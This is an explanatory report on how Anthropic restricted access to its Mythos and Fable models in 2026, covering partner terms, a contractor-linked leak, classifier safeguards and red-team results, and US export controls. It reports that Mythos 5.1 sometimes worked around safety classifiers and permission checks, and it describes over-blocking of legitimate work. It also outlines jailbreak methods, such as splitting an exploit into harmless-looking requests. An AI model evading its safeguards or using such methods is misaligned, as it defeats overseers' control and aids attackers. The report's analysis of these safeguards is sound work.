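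Amazon's cloud service Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated flags, which the program normally requires. Anthropic has therefore limited the program on Bedrock to organizations that are exempt from data retention. Members on other clouds are subject to data retention unless they have an exemption.

### Credits and prices

Glasswing's partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes) once they had used up Anthropic's credits, worth up to $100 million. At those prices, $100 million would buy four trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. Anthropic did not say that it divided the credits equally, but an equal split would come to $2 million each for 50 partners, or $500,000 each for the 200 partners it had after the June expansion.

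Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68% less than Mythos Preview's launch price in April. A scan of a large program that uses a billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens would have cost $37,500 at the April price and costs $12,000 now. A faster mode of Mythos 5.2 costs twice as much.

Price therefore limited what partners could do once their credits ran out, and it would have affected a small nonprofit far more than Apple or Google. In August, Anthropic created a fund with another $35 million in credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. It planned to begin with a few large grants for fixing flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. The credits pay for use of the model, so a project without enough people to review its output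 would still need money from elsewhere.

### Sharing, withdrawal and the unpublished terms

Anthropic placed only a weak duty on Glasswing's partners to share findings with one another, asking them to do so "to the extent they're able". A bank could decline because of its regulators, or a software maker because a flaw had not yet been fixed. By June, Anthropic reported that every member had been sharing with other partners, but it did not describe what or how much they shared. Anthropic made a firmer commitment for its own public report, which it set a 90-day deadline to publish.

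Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw a member's access to the Cyber Verification Program at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. This condition gives members some formal protection, but Anthropic alone decides whether a violation has occurred. A member that loses access still has the exploits it has built and knows about the unrepaired flaws it has found.

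Much of the legal detail is not public. Companies that serve clients have to accept the Anthropic Cyber Defender Partner Addendum, and an October version of Anthropic's guide to the program also required them to confirm six security commitments. The guide does not include the text of the addendum or the commitments. Anthropic also has not published the terms that Glasswing members signed or the security requirements that the June group had to meet.

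Outsiders therefore can't tell how quickly a partner must report a stolen account, what it owes if its carelessness causes an attack, or how long it must keep another company's flaw secret. These terms matter more than many of the published ones. A firm deadline for reporting a breach would give Anthropic a chance to close the account before much harm occurred, while a partner worried about liability might delay its report to consult lawyers.

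### The leak through a vendor

In the best-known failure of these controls, a Discord group got into Mythos Preview on launch day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that the handful of people in the group had used the model regularly since 7 April. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

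An employee of one of Anthropic's contractors apparently gave the group some help. Its members reportedly described themselves as curious, and Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that they had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating, and said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's systems or affected its own core systems.

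The group still had access when Bloomberg reported the story, two weeks after the launch. Later that month, VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut off the group's access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. No fuller account of the investigation seems to have become widely known since.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic had noticed the intruders before Bloomberg contacted it. If they did avoid hacking, classifiers for dangerous requests would have had little to flag. Catching them would have required checking who was using the model as well as what they asked it to do. Anthropic later cited stolen credentials as one reason for keeping data, which suggests it came to see this as a serious problem.

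*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, as saying that if a random forum could get access to Mythos, China already had. Lindner offered no evidence for this, and a contractor's lapse doesn't show that a foreign government exploited it. He argues more convincingly that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each new partner made it more likely that someone outside the group would get it too.

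### How the risk grows with the number of partners

A simple calculation illustrates Lindner's point. Suppose each organization has a 1% chance of leaking access and that the organizations' leaks are independent, so that one leak makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a given organization does not leak is 0.99. The chance that none of *n* organizations leaks is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

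P(at least one leak) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 50 partners this gives 39.5%, and with 200 partners it gives 86.6%. The result is sensitive to the assumed risk per organization:

| Assumed chance per organization | At least one leak among 50 | At least one leak among 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 5% | 92.3% | More than 99.9% |

The 1% is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and nobody has published a measured rate. The true rate would depend on how long the program runs, since an organization has more chances to leak in a year than in a month. It would also differ between a bank with hundreds of security staff and a nonprofit with two. The April case can't be used to estimate it, because the intruders came in through Anthropic's contractor rather than a partner. The calculation leaves out that route.

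The assumption that partners leak independently is also unrealistic. Partners use the same cloud services, hire some of the same contractors and follow the same instructions from Anthropic, so one weakness could expose many of them at once. In the extreme case, where the only possible cause of a leak is a single shared failure with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one leak is 1% whether there are 50 partners or 200, but the failure exposes all of them. Shared weaknesses therefore make leaks rarer but larger than the simple formula predicts. Partners can also learn from each other's accidents, which would lower the risk after the first one.

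By the same formula, Anthropic would have to reduce the risk per organization from 1% to about 0.25% to keep the overall chance of a leak at 39.5% while going from 50 partners to 200. Seat caps could help. If each person with access carries the same small risk, an organization with 25 users is about a third as likely to leak as one with 75. But 200 organizations with 25 users each would still give 5,000 people access to the model.

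Speed of detection matters just as much, because a leak of access does damage only while it lasts. Under the 1% assumption, Anthropic should expect an average of 0.5 leaks among 50 partners and two among 200. If each leak lasted two weeks, as the April one did at least, there would be an average of seven days of unauthorized use with 50 partners and 28 with 200. Anthropic could reduce the 28 days to seven by finding and closing each leak within three and a half days.

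## Turning a restricted model into a public one

On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after the launch of Project Glasswing, Anthropic began selling a Mythos-class model to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company had earlier considered existing safeguards insufficient for such a model. To address this, Anthropic offered one model in two forms. All customers got Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards covering hacking, biology and chemistry, while Glasswing's partners got Claude Mythos 5, with the hacking safeguards lifted.

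Fable and Mythos have identical weights and therefore the same underlying capabilities. Fable differs in the classifiers around it, which stop it from answering certain requests and usually pass them to a weaker model. Mythos comes in more than one configuration because Anthropic lifts safeguards only in the user's own field. In June, for example, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers but keep the hacking safeguards.

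Fable 5 also has a classifier to detect distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a rival. Anthropic needed this defense once anyone could buy access.

### One request, two forms

Anthropic screens hacking requests to Fable in two stages. A probe flags every conversation related to cybersecurity. A second language model, trained as a classifier, then checks the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block. Running this model on every conversation would presumably be slow and expensive.

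When Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale in July, it published four categories of request:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Building exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other public models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
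| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analyzing logs | Allow, with some accidental blocks |

Suppose a programmer who maintains software that opens image files asks Fable 5.2 to search the source code for flaws, write an exploit for the worst one, and then fix the flaw. Fable has allowed such searches since September, so it should do the first part itself. The exploit is high-risk dual use, so the classifiers should stop Fable and pass that part to Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the programmer. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also refuse. The fix is benign, so Fable should write it.

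Fable should also refuse the search if the programmer had only the compiled program. Anthropic treats searches of compiled software as more suspicious because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. Developers who use Fable through the API must set up the fallback to a weaker model themselves.

Mythos 5.2's answer depends on the programmer's verification tier. Defense Access covers finding the flaw and confirming it is real, and Red Team Access covers building the exploit. Under either tier, the model should refuse a request for ransomware.

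The classifiers handle biology in a similar way. When Fable 5 launched, a patient who asked it to explain a blood test would probably have got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Fable now answers most such questions. A researcher redesigning a virus to deliver gene therapy gets an answer from Opus 5, and has to join the life sciences program to use Mythos for that work.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* confirms that hacking requests still go to Opus 4.8, although Opus 5.5 is now available. This is probably because newer Opus models are themselves dangerous. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% on a test of rediscovering known flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. An older fallback model is safer, but it leaves unverified defenders further behind each time Anthropic improves Fable.

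### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

| Launch in 2026 | Public form | Restricted form | Who could use the restricted form | Price per million input and output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | None | Mythos Preview | About 50 invited organizations, and about 200 from June | $25 and $125 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | $10 and $50 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | A small set of vetted organizations; security teams could apply from October | $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1 |
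| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Security teams and life scientists who pass verification | $8 and $40 |

Most of the price cut came in June, when Mythos 5 launched at 60% less than Mythos Preview. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost the same, as do the two forms of 5.2, so vetted users don't pay extra for fewer blocks.

The timing fits the leaked draft in which Anthropic said the model had to become much more efficient before a general release. Capacity, as well as safeguards, limited public access, and it was still short at the general release. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks, and then to charge for it separately until the company had enough servers.

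Anthropic tightened Fable's hacking classifier at the end of June after a reported bypass, then loosened the biology classifier in August and allowed searches of source code in September. Meanwhile, the model behind these safeguards became more dangerous. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 built working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on its Firefox test, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, it succeeded in 222 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Someone who broke through Fable's safeguards now would gain much more than they would have in June.

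### How testers attacked the safeguards

In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the hacking safeguards. It then ran several kinds of test, as its launch post describes:

- With the fallback turned off and nobody trying to evade the classifiers, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks.
- An outside partner sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none.
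- An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing.
- The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

The last result deserves the most weight, because skilled testers made progress quickly. The bounty result also provides only limited reassurance. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000*r*), which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.003. The bounty result therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a rate of one jailbreak per 333 hours. That is about eight weeks of full-time work by one person, which a criminal group could easily put in. This is only a rough guide, because real testers differ in skill and learn as they go.

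Anthropic conceded at launch that preventing every universal jailbreak is likely impossible. It said the classifiers were meant to make such jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

Researchers at Amazon almost immediately found a smaller bypass. They used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report led the US government to impose export controls three days after the launch, and Anthropic took both forms offline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass exposed nothing dangerous, because Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

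Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. If Anthropic's account is right, the fix inconvenienced ordinary programmers and did little for security. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government had shown that it would act on a minor bypass.

Anthropic then began drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, running from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to those tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors.

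Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw just before then would have been serious, but one that reveals it now would score 0, because every scanner detects it. By this standard, Amazon's bypass would probably also score 0. A jailbreak of Fable also matters less on this scale as other public models catch up.

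The tests of Fable 5.1 in September were more informative because Anthropic described what went wrong. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get exploits for publicly documented flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, though, its testers split an attack into parts that looked defensive or educational, without telling Fable the target or the overall goal. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit after a second, less capable model supplied the crucial steps.

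A classifier that screens requests cannot catch a plan if the rules allow every part of it. Anthropic predicts that weaker models could have done as well without Fable's help. The method also took a lot of manual work and had to be adapted to each task, so it would be hard to use at scale.

Two other companies had less success. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 24 pieces of code with known flaws and got no working exploits. It also asked 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two. The blogger paddo (2026) adds in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. The design should fail this way, because the attacker gets only the weaker model's abilities.

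By September, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5 or 5.1. This is better evidence than the bounty because Fable 5 had been on general sale for about two months, though an attacker with a good jailbreak would have strong reason to keep it secret.

A model, like its users, can get around a classifier. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, apparently to finish its task. These cases, together with those in which it launched helper agents with the permission checks off, made up less than 0.01% of monitored exchanges.

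### Legitimate work that gets blocked

At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Nearly all of those sessions must have been harmless. If one session in 10,000 is an attack and 5% of sessions trigger the safeguards, a million sessions include 100 attacks and 50,000 triggers. Even if the classifiers catch every attack, 499 of every 500 triggers come from harmless sessions.

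Anthropic gave the classifiers a wide "safety margin", so they also block requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Axios that the launch was deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would get routed away from Fable.

Fallbacks also affect some users far more than the 5% average suggests. A novelist may never see one, while a biologist in June would have received almost nothing but fallbacks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The alternative was to withhold Fable from everyone for weeks or months while the company improved the classifier.

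Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable could now help with lab results, symptoms and clinical work. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. These fields are hard to unblock because useful and dangerous work can look the same. For example, scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

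Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards block far less defensive coding than Fable 5's did, but still more than Opus 5's. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not intended to make it. Blocking an honest penetration tester's request for an exploit is intended, so it doesn't count. The false positive rate therefore understates how often the safeguards block honest users.

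The safeguards can also reduce performance outside the restricted fields. After Fable 5 came back in July, users complained that it had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking company showed within a day that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic itself reported that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the hacking safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to hacking. For version 5.2, it reported a gap of only 0.7 points on a related science benchmark, with Fable at 74.6% and Mythos at 75.3%. Because the two benchmarks differ, the smaller gap doesn't prove that the classifiers improved.

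In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack, but the models refused, so it used an open Chinese model instead. A company under attack can't wait two days for a verification decision, so defenders who may need access should apply before an attack.

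### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI chose a similar split for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, the day Anthropic launched version 5.1, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The company said Astra could find unknown flaws and develop exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In testing, it found two zero-days and used them together in one attack.

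OpenAI called those with full access "alpha testers". They included the US government and companies in its trusted-access program, but OpenAI declined to name them. It planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its tier for most defenders, once it was confident in Astra's behavior. But Blue members still get the standard safeguards with the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

The public version refused 91.5% of requests in one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations and answered the other 8.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These results can't be compared with Fable's perfect score on single requests because the companies used different tests.

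OpenAI also handles suspicious requests differently. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the safeguards may slow, pause or stop a task, including long jobs unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the flagged action, while a task running through the API stops. Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model is better for a user who just needs an answer, but OpenAI's pause may be safer when an agent is about to act on its own, since a weaker model could still carry out a harmful action.

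The two companies made similar arrangements despite giving their models very different risk ratings. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 even though it put the model in the lower of its two tiers for hacking risk. It chose that tier because it had not yet seen the model develop new kinds of attack.

### Trusting a classifier instead of a list

For most customers, the split was a large improvement on Glasswing. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5, with its fallback switched on, came first on the testing company Artificial Analysis's broad index of ability, four points ahead of the next-best model, Opus 4.8. Most people who write, program or analyze data could therefore get nearly everything the model offered without waiting for Anthropic to judge them important enough for access.

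But the protection now depends on the model's safeguards instead of a list of approved partners. Under the list, an attacker had to get into a partner's account or find a dishonest insider. With Fable, anyone can buy an account and try to get past the safeguards. A stolen partner account gives one group access until Anthropic closes it, while a published universal jailbreak would work for everyone. However, Anthropic can retrain a classifier within weeks, as it did in June, and customers never get the weights, so they can't simply remove the safeguards.

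Imperfect classifiers can still make Fable's public release worthwhile if bypassing them is harder than getting the same help elsewhere, and for hacking it probably is. Skilled testers needed many hours to split an attack into harmless-looking requests, while an attacker could use an open-weight model with no classifier. As open-weight models improve, Fable's safeguards will prevent less harm, but bypassing them will also give attackers less that they couldn't get elsewhere.

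That reasoning is weaker for biology, where one success could do irreversible harm and the safeguards have to match what the model can do. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. In a later trial of Mythos 5.2, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished their task in 16 hours without it, though the model was still poor at judging which ideas were new or important.

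*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that the newer model remains below the higher threshold, but doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance. If Anthropic missed such a jump, it could sell the public a model whose safeguards were designed for a less dangerous one.

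## When governments approve the list

In April 2026 Anthropic decided by itself who could use Mythos Preview. By the end of June, Anthropic and OpenAI were both giving their newest models only to customers the US government had approved. Congress passed no law in between. The administration first made a private request, then issued an executive order asking for voluntary cooperation, and ten days later used export controls.

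### The April request

In late April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos Preview, for a total of about 120, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed the plan, and an administration official confirmed this to Bloomberg (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). The Journal's sources said officials feared that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve more customers without slowing the government's own use of the model.

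Anthropic answered that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was already discussing additional partners with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* later described the White House's objection as a matter of national security. More servers would have dealt with a capacity problem without preventing leaks, which had become a real worry after the Discord group gained access.

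The request had no obvious legal force. Still, Anthropic announced no expansion until 2 June, when it added about 150 organizations, twice the number the White House had objected to. Officials had presumably changed their minds by then, since Anthropic said its talks with the government had helped shape the new group.

At this stage, the government's formal role was to test models. In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, announced new agreements with developers. According to NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none so that evaluators can see what the models can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. They gave CAISI information about the models but no evident authority over who else could use them.

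### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on the same day that Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework, which would work like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of hacking ability.
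2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access.

The last step gave officials their first formal role in choosing partners. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though many news reports described them as a review before public release. A developer that followed every step could therefore keep a model from the public for much longer than a month. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press.

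The order rules out using this framework to create a mandatory license for new models. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These are largely the organizations that critics said Glasswing had left out. A separate clearinghouse, run with industry, would coordinate the search for software flaws so that teams don't scan the same code, and would decide which flaws to fix first.

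Even a voluntary framework was a reversal for Trump, who on his first day back in office had revoked a Biden administration rule requiring AI companies to give the government their safety test results.

### The 12 June directive

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before Anthropic gave either model to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

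Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, presumably including Mythos Preview. If so, Glasswing's partners lost an upgrade but could keep using the older model.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. But officials thought Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's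 chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it warned customers that the problem went beyond people logging in to Claude. For example, if an American software company had built Fable into an internal tool, each request from a Canadian engineer in its Seattle office could count as an export to Canada under the directive, even if the engineer didn't know which model the tool used.

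### Was it legal?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds the letter cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

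The regulation fits the directive badly, because it concerns a short list of countries and the directive covered foreigners from all of them. A more basic problem is that customers receive only the model's answers, never the model. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it.

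The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can legally count as exporting it, but only if someone "releases" the technology or its source code. The government's best reply is probably that selling a model's answers reveals some of the technology, because buyers can use them to train another model (distillation). The essay responds that the rules on these domestic releases already exempt object code, the compiled form of a program, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it.

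The analogy is good, though Anthropic has weakened it somewhat by often complaining that Chinese laboratories actually extract its models' abilities this way.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the directive was lawful. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority for it plausible and the facts unclear. He has also suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology. According to the Harvard essay, however, Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention their answers.

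On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. The department withdrew its controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. If so, the next developer to get such a letter will face the same uncertainty. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

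### Two approved lists on one day

In a second letter, sent on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organizations named in an annex, and to their foreign employees, without a license. He also let Anthropic's own foreign staff use the model again. Bove reports that more than 100 companies and federal agencies were approved, all of them American. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

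Fable 5 stayed off, even though it is the version with the hacking safeguards. This makes sense because officials knew exactly who would be using Mythos, whereas anyone could buy Fable, and its only protection was a set of classifiers that officials had just lost confidence in.

Hours before Anthropic announced this partial return, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna. Only about 20 customers could use them. OpenAI did not name any of these customers (ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). OpenAI described the approval process as sending names to the government and getting feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026).

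OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI did not want this to become the usual procedure, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders, businesses and foreign partners, but the company agreed to it as the quickest way to a broad release.

OpenAI had judged Sol to be below its own "Critical" threshold for hacking. In tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, the model found bugs and some components of an exploit, but did not build a complete attack without help. But OpenAI also reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Officials who had worried about 70 more organizations using Mythos Preview had some reason to hesitate before millions of people got a model with similar skills.

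OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and legally it was. But refusing would have been risky, because its main rival had just lost two products overnight.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Imposed a license requirement, with penalties | Asked for a limited release |
| Models affected | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, already launched | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, before launch |
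| First approved customers | More than 100 US companies and agencies, for Mythos 5 only | About 20, unnamed |
| How officials approved them | A list attached to Lutnick's letter | Feedback on names that OpenAI supplied |
| General release | Fable 5 returned on 1 July | 9 July |

### What the companies agreed to

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the promises Lutnick said he had obtained. Anthropic would look for and address security risks on its own initiative, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

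Anthropic described its side of the agreement in more detail. It promised the government:

- earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during testing;
- quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and its reports on attackers before publication;
- dedicated teams and computing power for joint research;
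- help in developing a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Nothing on this list lets officials veto a customer. But the promise about protocols is vague enough that it could lead to a veto, and even without one, the power to reimpose controls gives officials plenty of influence.

Anthropic also wrote that CAISI had tested Fable's safeguards from before the shutdown and after the repair, and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the shutdown. CAISI may have reached that view too late to affect the decision.

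OpenAI's publicly known concessions were practical. It delayed the general release, shared the names of its first customers and sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions while CAISI tested the model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the review involved the treasury secretary, the national cyber director and Lutnick. According to Quartz (2026), he described "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. Sol went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

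When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. This matches the executive order but is harder to reconcile with what happened in June, when one company could not supply its customers without a license and the other waited for officials to finish their questions.

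Altman also confirmed to reporters that OpenAI and the administration were still discussing a possible government stake in the company. If they agreed on one, officials would review models from both a company the government partly owned and that company's competitors.

### Allies, the EU and foreign banks

The directive made no exception for friendly countries. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but its staff formally needed a license, as a Chinese company did. Glasswing had just admitted organizations from more than 15 countries, so the directive cut off many new foreign partners from Mythos 5 within days of the model's launch.

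The approval of 26 June did not help them either, because it covered only American organizations. When the formal controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access for its international partners. On 9 July Quartz reported that Mythos 5 remained limited to a narrow set of American organizations.

Foreign banks were in a weak position throughout. The only bank that Anthropic named in April was the American bank JPMorganChase, and a list of US organizations excluded any bank based in Frankfurt or Tokyo. Such a bank could still apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios reported that in May OpenAI was already helping allied governments and American agencies join that program.

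PPC Land (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had reached a deal with Anthropic for access to Mythos, but ENISA did not start testing Mythos 5 until September. Talks over terms were slow, and Anthropic's need to coordinate with Washington may have added to the delay.

Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. They were right that Europe could lose access on a Friday evening for reasons it had no part in. But building a comparable European model would take years, so for now their practical choice is between American models and open-weight ones, mostly Chinese, that Washington can't turn off.

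In August it was still unclear whether a foreign government could count as a "trusted partner" under the new framework. Axios asked the EU, which declined to comment, and Britain, which did not reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

### Was the government right to step in?

Lutnick warned in his letter of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to Karen Freifeld of Reuters. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for the alarm. He said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", though Sacks acknowledged that there was some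 truth in that.

Sacks had a point. Anthropic had spent two months telling officials that this kind of model was too dangerous to sell without strong safeguards. When a large company then reported a flaw in those safeguards, officials could not be sure how serious it was, and waiting for an attack to find out would have been reckless. An elected government also has a better claim than a private company to decide what foreign intelligence services may use. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it uses a transparent process set out in law.

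Anthropic argued that evidence of one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now teaches at Stanford and works for the AI security company Corridor, agreed. After reading an analysis of Amazon's research, he said he had found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not already pose. He said that if the administration wanted to beat China, the action was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do", and told reporters that practically nobody in cybersecurity believed it had a factual basis.

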